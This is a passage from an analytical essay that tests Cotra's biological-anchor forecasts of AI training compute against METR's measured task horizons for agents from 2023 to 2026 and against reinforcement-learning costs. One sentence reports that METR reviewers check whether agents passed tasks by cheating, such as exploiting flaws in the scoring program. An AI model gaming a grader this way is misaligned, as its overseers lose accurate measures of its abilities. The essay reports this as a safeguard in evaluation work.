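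Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on this by replacing the physical limit with the efficiency of a human body or brain. They reported upper bounds of 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, just below Cotra's estimate. They warned that their draft might not be fully fact-checked, and these totals look wrong. A brain performing 1e15 FLOP per second on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP per joule. A billion years of the Earth's energy budget is 4e33 joules, which at that efficiency gives 2e47 FLOP. Erdil's deduction for energy that doesn't contribute to evolution brings this down to between 2e44 and 2e45 FLOP, close to his own estimate.

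Both results are upper bounds for life as a whole, and nervous systems use only a small part of life's energy. Cotra's estimate of 1e41 is below them, but a bound four orders of magnitude higher does little to confirm it.

| Consideration | Effect on 1e41 FLOP, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| One simple simulated world | Almost none |
| Separate simulated surroundings for every worm | +7 |
| Simulating every atom | +19 |
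| Luck in Earth's history | 0 to +6 |
| Energy-based ceiling | +4 |
| Better search than natural selection | Negative, size unknown |

### Two seconds of evolution

At Cotra's rate of 1e25 FLOP per second, GPT-4's training run equals about two seconds of evolution's computation, and Grok 4's equals 50 seconds. Even if algorithms have improved as fast as Epoch AI estimates, the largest recent runs equal only about 11 hours of it.

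GPT-4 passed the bar exam, although someone who applied the anchor blindly would therefore have expected it to be about as capable as a worm, as Ahuja and Schmidt point out. For language, coding and general knowledge, the premise that human-designed training is about as efficient as natural selection is wrong by an enormous factor. The anchor can still be right as a central estimate only if some ability that GPT-4 lacked, such as seeing a project through over months, takes about 1e16 times as much computation to train as everything GPT-4 could do.

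In 2020 Cotra had already observed that AlphaStar's training used less computation than evolution performed in a second, which should have made it about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. This was one reason she thought evolution's total computation would probably be more than enough, and partly why she gave the anchor only 10%. GPT-4 is a broader and more striking example, so it justifies cutting the 10% further, but by less than if she had not already considered the point.

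A commenter on Erdil's post argued that a theory based on evolution's total computation completely fails to account for the success of deep learning, and that this undermines Cotra's whole report. Erdil replied that the evolution figure is an upper bound and was never Cotra's central estimate. He didn't think a decade in which training compute grew by six or seven orders of magnitude was strong evidence about whether general intelligence needs 1e40 FLOP.

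Erdil is right that a run of 1e25 FLOP can't refute an upper bound of 1e41. People who use the anchors to bound the date of transformative AI, as Karnofsky does in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, can therefore keep the evolution anchor regardless of GPT-4's results. They have more reason to worry about the environment and luck, because either could mean that 1e41 FLOP is too little to repeat what evolution did.

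### What human text supplies

GPT-4 was trained on text written by people whose brains evolution had already produced and whose knowledge had accumulated over thousands of years. Its training may seem to have taken little computation only because the 2e25 FLOP figure excludes the computation that went into producing that text.

GPT-4's 13 trillion training tokens are about 1e13 words. If a person takes a second to write each word, with a brain running at 1e15 FLOP per second, writing them all takes roughly 1e28 FLOP, 13 orders of magnitude below the anchor. The brains of everyone who has ever lived, about 1e11 people at 1e24 FLOP each, have performed around 1e35 FLOP, a millionth of the anchor's total.

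The gap closes only if the total includes the computation that went into evolving the human brain. But then every system that learns from people requires at least 1e41 FLOP, however it works, and the figure no longer helps anyone predict how much computation developers will need, because they don't have to repeat what evolution has already done.

The objection does limit what GPT-4 shows, because its training is no evidence that a network could invent language or mathematics from scratch with little compute. DeepMind's AlphaZero did learn chess and Go without human games, but board games have exact rules, take very little compute to simulate and always produce a clear result. Text also contains only what people have written down, so a model can't learn to carry out a month's work with the same savings in compute.

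### Pope's argument

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains why natural selection might be such a poor guide to how much compute training takes. He was arguing against the idea that AI will make a sudden leap in ability because our ancestors did, but his reasoning also applies to the anchor.

When an animal dies, almost everything it has learned is lost, and only a slight change in the mix of genes reaches the next generation. Pope supposes that a human brain updates itself twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, compared with a single update to the genes. Culture lets people pass on some of this learning. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

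AI developers have no reason to copy such a wasteful arrangement. They put most of their compute into one large model and use small runs to tune the process, rather than splitting it among millions of tiny models and deleting each one after it has learned something. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Researchers have tried training in two nested loops, somewhat like evolution and learning within a lifetime, but Pope cites a case in which removing almost all of the inner loop's computation made little difference to the results.

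This also weakens the objection about human text. A person raised without culture wouldn't pass a bar exam either. Humans advanced so quickly because they inherited knowledge, and a language model starts with a large share of that knowledge.

Pope's argument fits the evolution anchor imperfectly, because most of the anchor's computation took place in worms, which learn very little. Their nervous systems mainly kept them alive long enough for natural selection to test them. Training an AI agent on long tasks uses computation in a similar way, since the agent may have to work for hours before anyone can score the result. Developers can avoid discarding what a model has learned, but they can't always avoid running long tests. Pope also concludes that forecasters have no reason to refer to evolution when predicting the pace of AI. That seems right for a central estimate but too strong for an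 upper bound, which depends only on evolution having succeeded once.

### The genome anchor

The genome anchor avoids evolution's huge populations but keeps its slow feedback. Its assumptions are almost the reverse of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

| | Genome anchor | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7.5e8 | 1.8e12 |
| FLOP per subjective second | 1e16 | 1.7e12 |
| Experience per feedback signal | About 5 years | About a third of a second |
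| Feedback signals in training | About 2e9 | 1.3e13 |

The comparison doesn't test the small parameter count. GPT-4 shows that a network with many parameters and little computation per parameter works well, but not that one with few parameters and much more computation per parameter would fail. Nobody has built a network that reuses each parameter millions of times per step. A separate reason to doubt the number is that mice and humans have genomes of essentially the same size, so 7.5e8 bytes can't be what distinguishes a human-level learner from a mouse.

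GPT-4 is more direct evidence about the computation per subjective second, because it did a great deal with far less than the anchor assumes. If a transformative model could run on as little computation, the anchor's median would fall from 3e33 to about 5e29 FLOP. GPT-4 wasn't transformative, so this calculation shows only how much the median depends on that input.

The assumption that feedback takes a generation has held up least well. According to Pope, this delay was a limitation of natural selection that developers needn't share, and models learned to pick up new tasks from a prompt without that wait.

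In 2020, Cotra argued against this anchor partly by calculating that, if the computation needed for learning to learn depended on the size of a mouse's genome, a model that could master new video games in about an hour would cost only around $2 million to train. No one had produced such a model despite various attempts. Models' ability to learn from prompts makes this objection less persuasive, but it doesn't support the anchor, because the ability came from predicting text rather than from a modest number of long episodes.

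On Cotra's looser reading, the genome indicates only how much long practice an ordinary network needs. At one episode per byte, that would be about 7.5e8 episodes, each lasting years. GPT-4's training included no such episodes, so it can't show whether this number is right, but training agents on long tasks can. If a model learns to do month-long work from thousands of long attempts rather than hundreds of millions, the genome is a poor guide to how much long practice is needed.

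## Measured task horizons of AI agents, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, GPT-4 could rarely finish a task that would take a skilled person more than a few minutes. By late 2026, the best agents could finish software tasks that would take such a person about a working week. These lengths come from the testing group METR, which calls its measure a time horizon. Cotra's formula also contains a horizon, and training compute rises in direct proportion to it. The two horizons measure different things, so METR's figures can be used in her formula only with care, and only for a rough check of whether training compute rose as predicted.

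### How METR measures a horizon

In January 2026, METR's test suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks would take a person from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Each comes with a program that marks the result as a pass or a failure.

METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them, giving them the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where nobody has produced a usable time, METR uses an expert's estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals have about five years' experience on average but don't know the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, though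 someone who already knew the code might be much quicker.

Next, METR connects a model to software that lets it run commands and see the results. This agent attempts every task six to eight times. Reviewers check whether the agent passed any runs by cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

The last step is to fit a curve to the agent's successes and failures. With the terms rearranged, the curve that METR uses is

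Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A fitting program finds the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and the chance of success is exactly one half, which is why h is called the 50% horizon.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The curve then gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 33% on a 40-hour task. The 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. METR (2026) warns that the 80% figure isn't an independent measurement, since h and β determine the whole curve.

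A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. By a long task, METR means something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once.

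Most jobs are messier than METR's tasks. METR scores its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average score is 3.2 and no task scores above 8. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all kinds of paid work.

### Why the two horizons differ

Cotra's effective horizon length is how much experience each training signal takes, while METR's horizon is the length of task the finished model can do. A developer could know one exactly without knowing the other.

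GPT-4 was trained to predict the next token, which gave it a training signal about every third of a subjective second. METR puts its task horizon at about three and a half minutes (210 seconds), some 600 times longer than the experience behind each signal. GPT-4 could do these longer tasks because what it learned from single tokens carried over to them. By contrast, a small network trained on a few hundred month-long episodes would have an effective horizon of a month but might well fail at every task.

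The units also differ, since METR counts human working time and Cotra counts a model's subjective time by how much it processes. At three tokens a second, 12 hours of subjective time comes to about 130,000 tokens. An agent doing a task that takes a person 12 hours might process far fewer tokens, or far more if it has to read a lot of code and restart several times.

An agent with a week-long task horizon isn't evidence that anyone has trained a medium-horizon network, even though a working week falls within Cotra's medium band of 17 minutes to 12 days. Its developer may have trained it with feedback at much shorter intervals.

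METR's time horizon doesn't explain how an agent succeeds or fails. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of maths and programming puzzles, and also tries a different curve in which the chance of success decays exponentially with the time a human needs. The two curves rank the models in much the same way and give similar horizons. The horizon is therefore a convenient summary of a model's results on one set of tasks, rather than a fixed property of the model.

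### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5, original suite | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes to 4 hours 41 minutes |
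| GPT-5, January 2026 suite | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 16 hours or more | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 suite | 2026 | About a working week | – |

GPT-5 appears twice because METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. The change raised GPT-5's measured horizon by 55% and lowered the original GPT-4's by 35%. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had made recent models' horizons up to 20% too long. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, but the one for Opus 4.5 doesn't and should be nearer five hours.

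When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model had passed so many of the tasks that the suite could no longer measure how good it was.

That November, METR published results from a new task suite in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than any of the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. This applies to tasks that a program can check (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models did much worse on METR's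 new tests of judgement.

A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. The long-run trend was slower, with the horizon doubling about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025 (a little over six months, which METR rounds to seven). On the January 2026 suite, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and every 89 days from 2024 onwards. The original suite gave 165 and 109 days for the same two periods, so the choice of tasks makes some difference, but the doubling time shortened on both.

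Going from 3.5 minutes to a 40-hour week is an increase by a factor of about 690. Given the uncertainty in GPT-4's time horizon, the factor could be anywhere from 350 to 1,500, even if the 40-hour figure were exact.

### Did the cost of training rise as fast?

In Cotra's formula, training compute is proportional to horizon length, provided the model's size and the number of training signals stay the same. If effective horizons have grown 690-fold, as task horizons have, then training a 2026 agent should have taken about 690 times as much compute as training GPT-4, or 1.4e28 FLOP.

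No known training run is close to that. The largest, Grok 4's, used 5e26 FLOP, 24 times as much as GPT-4's. If we use Grok 4's compute as a stand-in for the compute behind the best agents of 2026, the horizon has grown about 29 times as much as raw compute.

Cotra's formula assumes fixed algorithms, however, so the fairer comparison uses 2020-equivalent FLOP. The conversion depends on how fast algorithms improved over the three and a half years between GPT-4's methods and those of 2026.

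| Assumed rate of algorithmic progress | Growth in compute since GPT-4 | Growth in horizon divided by growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw FLOP) | 24 times | 29 |
| Cotra, halving every 3 years | 53 times | 13 |
| Cotra, halving every 2 years | 80 times | 9 |
| 1.5 times a year | 98 times | 7 |
| 1.7 times a year | 150 times | 5 |
| Epoch AI, 3 times a year | 1,100 times | 0.6 |

A figure of 1 in the last column would mean that compute had grown exactly in proportion to the horizon. At Cotra's own rates of algorithmic progress, compute has grown much less than the rule requires, and at Epoch's rate it has grown somewhat more. The figure would be 1 if algorithms improved about 2.6 times a year, which is well inside the range of published estimates. The test would be much more useful if the rate of algorithmic progress were better known.

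OpenAI may also have trained GPT-6 Astra with much more compute than the stand-in value of 5e26 FLOP, which would lower every figure in the last column.

Comparing individual models avoids some of this. On METR's original suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes, about 20 times longer, with 24 times the compute. Those two models alone fit the proportional rule almost perfectly, with no allowance for better algorithms. But Claude Opus 4, released less than two months before Grok 4, had a horizon of 86 minutes, 16 times GPT-4's, with only about 7 times GPT-4's compute on Epoch's speculative estimate. Grok 4 used more than three times as much compute as Opus 4, yet the confidence intervals on their horizons overlap almost entirely.

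ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that none of the training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought a very large jump. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress was faster but still fairly smooth. If total compute were what mattered most, one would expect an unusually large run to stand out more than this.

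### What a link between the horizons would imply

In the row for a halving every two years, an 80-fold increase in compute yielded a 690-fold increase in the horizon. This would mean that the compute required rises roughly as the horizon to the power 0.67, since 690^0.67 is about 80. A horizon 1,000 times longer would then need only about 100 times more compute. Starting from the short-horizon median of 1e31 FLOP, the medium-horizon median would fall from 3e34 to about 1e33 and the long-horizon median from 1e38 to about 1e35. Both would still be far beyond any existing training run, but the long-horizon anchor would no longer look unattainable.

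The two horizons could also move together by keeping a fixed ratio. GPT-4 could do tasks about 600 times longer than its effective horizon. If that ratio has held, an agent that can do a week's work has an effective horizon of only about four minutes, which is still in Cotra's short band. A project of 2,000 working hours, about a year for one person, would need an effective horizon of about three hours, less than the medium-horizon anchor's median. The long-horizon anchor would then be unnecessary for most work, but the proportional rule would be unaffected.

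Both calculations assume that a model's effective horizon tracks its task horizon, which nobody has tested. Developers don't publish their models' effective horizons, and these may have grown much less than the task horizons, or hardly at all. If an agent learned to do long tasks mostly from feedback on short ones, the comparison gives no evidence about how much compute long-horizon training takes.

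The proportional rule could also be exactly right for training on long tasks and still have had little effect on total compute. Suppose such training took 0.1% of the compute in an early model, and predicting text took the rest. Multiplying the compute for long tasks by 690 would raise the total by only about 70%. Long tasks would then account for about 40% of the compute, so another 690-fold increase would raise the total far more. Developers' growing use of reinforcement learning makes this a serious possibility.

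In Cotra's formula, halving the size of a network cuts training compute by a factor of about 3.5. If the developers of recent agents used smaller networks than the totals suggest, they could have used the saved compute to train with longer effective horizons.

### The trouble with long tasks

Long task horizons are measured much less reliably than short ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 suite take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so the top of Opus 4.6's interval, 66 hours, is more than twice as long as any task it attempted. For this reason, Cotra (2026) does not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which she wrote after joining METR. The new suite has longer tasks, but most of their human times are estimates as well.

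Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of them can change the result substantially. About 15% of the January suite is public. When METR left those tasks out, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a small group of machine-learning research problems called RE-Bench, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every attempt after Opus 4.5 had always failed it. METR thinks the high scores are genuine and not a result of Opus 4.6 having seen the problems in training, and Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

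Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve, and better results can even lower them. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on trivial tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted curve flatter. A flatter curve stays above 50% out to longer task lengths, where there is little data to correct it. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

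The human times used to measure task length are also imprecise. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately ones whose length has been overstated, which makes the best agents look better than they are. A rough correction shortens Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, although METR can't rule out a correction of zero or of 60%.

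Other errors have the opposite effect. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and the people who would have taken longest are presumably the most likely to give up. In HCAST, which supplies most of the suite's tasks, 61% of human attempts succeeded, and only 110 of 189 tasks had even one success, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from the end of November 2026, found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens the agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. If the human times are all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

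This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor also multiplies every model's horizon by that factor, so the ratios between horizons, including the 690-fold increase, don't change. Errors that affect only the longest tasks could change the increase, but they would have to be large to alter the conclusion. If the largest of METR's 25 to 40% corrections applies to the working week, the increase since GPT-4 is about 400-fold, which still exceeds the growth in compute at every rate in the table except Epoch's.

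ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people. If so, the recorded times for harder tasks are too short compared with those for easier ones, and the horizon's doubling time is shorter than METR reports. The public data aren't enough to test this.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

A different problem affects the GPT-4 end of the comparison. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with time.

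They found that difficulty for an AI rises fairly steadily with the time a task takes a person over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

The models of GPT-4's generation have horizons in or near this flat stretch, where METR's curve fits worst. A model slightly better than GPT-4 could therefore have had a horizon several times longer than GPT-4's three and a half minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves almost coincide.

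This greatly affects the comparison of compute with horizon. If going from GPT-4's level to 30 minutes took little new ability, only the 80-fold climb from 30 minutes to 40 hours needs explaining. At the three slowest rates of algorithmic progress in the table, compute has grown by 53 to 98 times. That is about as fast as Cotra's rule requires, rather than more slowly, as it first appeared. The calculation is crude, because developers must have used some of that compute to get from GPT-4's level to 30 minutes. But it means the medium- and long-horizon anchors can't be discounted simply because 690 is larger than 80.

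Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their method gives each model an ability score without using human completion times, and once rescaled, these scores follow METR's published horizons almost exactly. So the steady improvement is real, even if a tenfold increase in horizon means different things at different points on the scale.

It is uncertain whether the trend will continue. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, agents would go from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months. METR has found that an exponential curve fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. But in Jonas Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), four growth curves fit the January 2026 data equally well and give very different forecasts.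 Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between task length and difficulty may change for tasks longer than those METR had tested. Above 30 hours, difficulty could rise slowly with length again, in which case agents would progress quickly, or it could rise steeply, in which case they would get stuck.

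## How agents were trained to do longer tasks

OpenAI gave GPT-4 very little practice at long tasks, but developers have since given their agents a great deal. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors imply that this practice should have taken fairly little compute, while the medium- and long-horizon anchors imply that it should have taken thousands or millions of times as much as the rest of training.

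*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Jared Kaplan, Anthropic, 2026) describes two stages of training. A model first learns to predict text, in pretraining, and then learns skills such as solving problems and writing code, through reinforcement learning. Pretraining gives a signal at every token, so the effective horizon, the amount of experience per signal, is about a third of a subjective second. In reinforcement learning, an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens before a program runs its code and returns a single score.

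At three tokens a second, an attempt of 10,000 tokens lasts 56 subjective minutes, and one of a million tokens lasts almost four days. Both are within Cotra's medium band, so developers have been doing some medium-horizon training for a couple of years. The amount they needed is what matters for the anchors.

### Signals per FLOP

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the two stages by counting the bits of information a model could learn from each. GPT-4 chooses between about 100,000 possible tokens, so seeing the right one can reveal at most 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict most of the text, which leaves about 3 bits per token. A pass-or-fail score reveals at most 1 bit, and only when the model passes half the time. If the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, the score reveals very little.

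Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt by the first reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, used about 12,000 on each problem from the AIME, a school mathematics contest. For agents, he guessed a million tokens, because METR had allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million per task, counting both what it read and what it wrote.

Suppose the network has 2.8e11 active parameters, like GPT-4. Learning from one token of text takes 6 FLOP per active parameter, or 1.7e12 FLOP. In reinforcement learning the model must generate the token first, which brings the total to about 8 FLOP per active parameter. A 10,000-token attempt then takes 10,000 × 8 × 2.8e11 = 2.2e16 FLOP.

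| | Pretraining | 10,000-token attempts | Million-token attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective time per signal | A third of a second | 56 minutes | 3.9 days |
| FLOP per signal | 1.7e12 | 2.2e16 | 2.2e18 |
| Bits per signal | About 3 | At most 1 | At most 1 |
| Signals from 1e25 FLOP | 6e12 | 4.5e8 | 4.5e6 |

Per FLOP, pretraining offers about 40,000 times as many bits as the shorter attempts and 4 million times as many as the longer ones.

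These numbers allow a check of Cotra's formula. With a K of 1,700, the formula implies that a network of GPT-4's total size would need about 1.1e13 signals to learn from. Training would take 2.4e29 FLOP if each signal were the score for a 10,000-token attempt, and 2.4e31 if each attempt were a million tokens. All the compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough for only one in 500 of the scores in the first case and one in 50,000 in the second. Agents still learned to do tasks of this kind, so they can't have learned them from scratch, as the formula assumes for a medium-horizon network. Most of what they needed must have come from pretraining, which is good evidence for the short-horizon reading.

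Ord acknowledged limits to his argument. His figures are ceilings, and a model may learn less from either source. Developers can also give partial credit, which carries more than one bit. And some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters at all.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a speculative explanation for why reinforcement learning improves models so quickly. Reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect results in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and sometimes produces strong gains after ten, which pretraining never does. The post suggests that this is because every bit in a score concerns success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern something else. As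 support, it says that a model improves less than with reinforcement learning when developers train it to predict the text of its own successful attempts, even though it then gets a signal at every token from the same data. The post gives no figures for this comparison.

According to the same post, however, a few bits can teach a model only a limited amount. Reinforcement learning works when the model can almost do the task already, and it could not teach a language from nothing. For harder tasks, developers therefore add a stage called mid-training, in which the model predicts text that resembles the behaviour they want, such as records of agents at work. These records are long, but the model still gets a training signal at every token. A developer with good records of month-long projects may be able to teach much of the skill this way, with an effective horizon of under a second.

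Ord expects the shortage of bits in reinforcement learning to limit the breadth of what models learn. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects nobody had in mind, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 turned out to have abilities that surprised even OpenAI. Reinforcement learning improves the skills developers choose to train. DeepMind once hoped that a system trained on one Atari game would learn the next more easily, but found that it usually learned the next one less well. The best argument for the longer horizons in Ord's analysis is that long-task ability may spread this poorly between kinds of work. If it does, each profession may need its own long training, and a model that could transform the economy would cost far more to train than one that writes software.

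### What the practice cost

*DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) gives the clearest early figures. It reports that turning DeepSeek's V3 model into R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or about 5% of the 2.8 million used to train V3. In the first part of this work, the model made roughly 5 million attempts at problems with checkable answers. At one bit each, the scores for those attempts hold less information than a typical photograph. The model's score on the AIME rose from about 16% to over 70%, and its attempts grew from a few hundred tokens to several thousand without anyone instructing it to write more.

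According to SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained base, GPT-4o. In METR's original tests, GPT-4o had a time horizon of about nine minutes and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours 17 minutes, a 15-fold increase without a new base. Pretraining alone had not produced this ability, which counts against the idea that models learn to do long tasks just by training on enough text. But the ability was cheap to add at first. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning was still a small fraction of the cost of training when OpenAI made o1 and o3.

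*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., October 2025) was the first large public study of how the second stage scales. It used more than 400,000 chip-hours, including 100,000 on a single run. As compute grew, results followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off at a ceiling. Bigger base models reached a higher ceiling and learned faster. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey of the field, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. It seems that the better a model's short-horizon training, the less practice it needs afterwards. However, the study used mathematics and coding tasks that were much shorter than an agent's.

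Developers have since used far more compute for post-training. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert (November 2026), shows SemiAnalysis's estimates of how Anthropic and OpenAI combined divided their compute. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the estimated share for pretraining fell from 67% to 7%, and the share for reinforcement learning and other post-training rose from 5% to 55%.

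These shares give a rough effective horizon for the whole of training. If the second stage uses eight times as much compute as pretraining, total compute is nine times that of pretraining, while the number of signals hardly changes because scores are so rare. The average experience per signal rises from a third of a second to about three seconds, which is still near the bottom of Cotra's short band, with its median of 32 seconds. To raise the average to her medium-horizon median of 8.8 hours, developers would have to use about 95,000 times as much compute on long practice as on pretraining.

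The shares cover two companies' entire operations, including experiments and work on many models, so the ratio for any one agent could be quite different. But even a ratio of 100 would give only about half a minute. By Cotra's way of calculating training compute, the agents of 2026 came from short-horizon training that included some very long practice.

Total training compute also stayed low. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP in training, which is under five times GPT-4's compute. This suggests that Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is too high a stand-in for at least some of the best agents. If Claude Opus 4.6 is one of these models, its horizon is about 200 times GPT-4's, with less than five times the raw compute. Better algorithms would have to account for the rest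 of the gain, and at Epoch AI's threefold improvement a year they just about could.

The trend in post-training compute fits the short-horizon reading less well. Post-training's share of the two companies' compute rose 11-fold in under three years and is now more than half. If their total compute tripled every year, an assumption used here for illustration, post-training compute would have risen more than 200-fold. Meanwhile, agents' horizons grew a few hundredfold, from minutes to a working week. These increases are close to the proportional relationship in Cotra's formula, so practice on long tasks may have seemed to need little compute only because it began as such a small share of training.

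The growth in spending doesn't prove that agents needed it, since companies also train agents on more kinds of task and try more methods. Pretraining has improved as well. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI released in November to show that the company's base models, up to and including GPT-6.2 Astra, have kept getting better at predicting code they hadn't seen. The effect of the second stage is fairly clear only for the period when OpenAI kept the same base model.

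### How long the practice tasks were

If a model trained on hour-long tasks could do month-long ones, that would be strong evidence for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. The published evidence shows a much smaller jump in task length.

The leading companies don't disclose the length of their training tasks, but Microsoft AI has published a chart, reproduced by Lambert, of a million attempts from one day of a production run. The median attempt took the model 7 minutes for mathematics or science problems, 51 minutes for web research, and 93 minutes and 249 turns (rounds of acting and seeing the result) for software engineering. If the model works about five times as fast as a person, 93 minutes corresponds to a full working day for a person, and half of the software engineering attempts were longer. An agent that can do a week's work may therefore have trained on tasks only a few times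 shorter.

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to jump straight to much longer tasks. A model that always fails gets no information from its scores, so developers have to choose tasks it can sometimes complete and lengthen them as it improves. This gradual lengthening is compatible with any of the neural network anchors. It would favour the shorter-horizon ones only if each increase in length took very little extra training.

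Microsoft's figure also bears on the genome anchor. On the looser reading of that anchor, an ordinary network needs about 7.5e8 long episodes. A run that makes a million attempts a day would reach that number in a little over two years, so it is no longer absurdly high. However, these attempts last hours, while the anchor assumes episodes that last years. Nobody has shown that a model needs that many episodes either, and DeepSeek got its large gains in mathematics from a few million.

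Time may come to limit training more than compute does. A commenter on ryan_greenblatt's 2025 post on timelines observed that an AI learning to do eight-month tasks might need more than two months to produce one attempt. An agent five times as fast as a person would need 400 hours, or 17 days, for a project of 2,000 working hours. Attempts can run in parallel, but the model has to finish one batch before it can learn from it and start the next. A hundred such steps would take more than four years. Cotra's formula has no term for this delay. The delay gives developers a strong reason to look for feedback within a project, whatever the anchors imply about compute.

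### Answering without written reasoning

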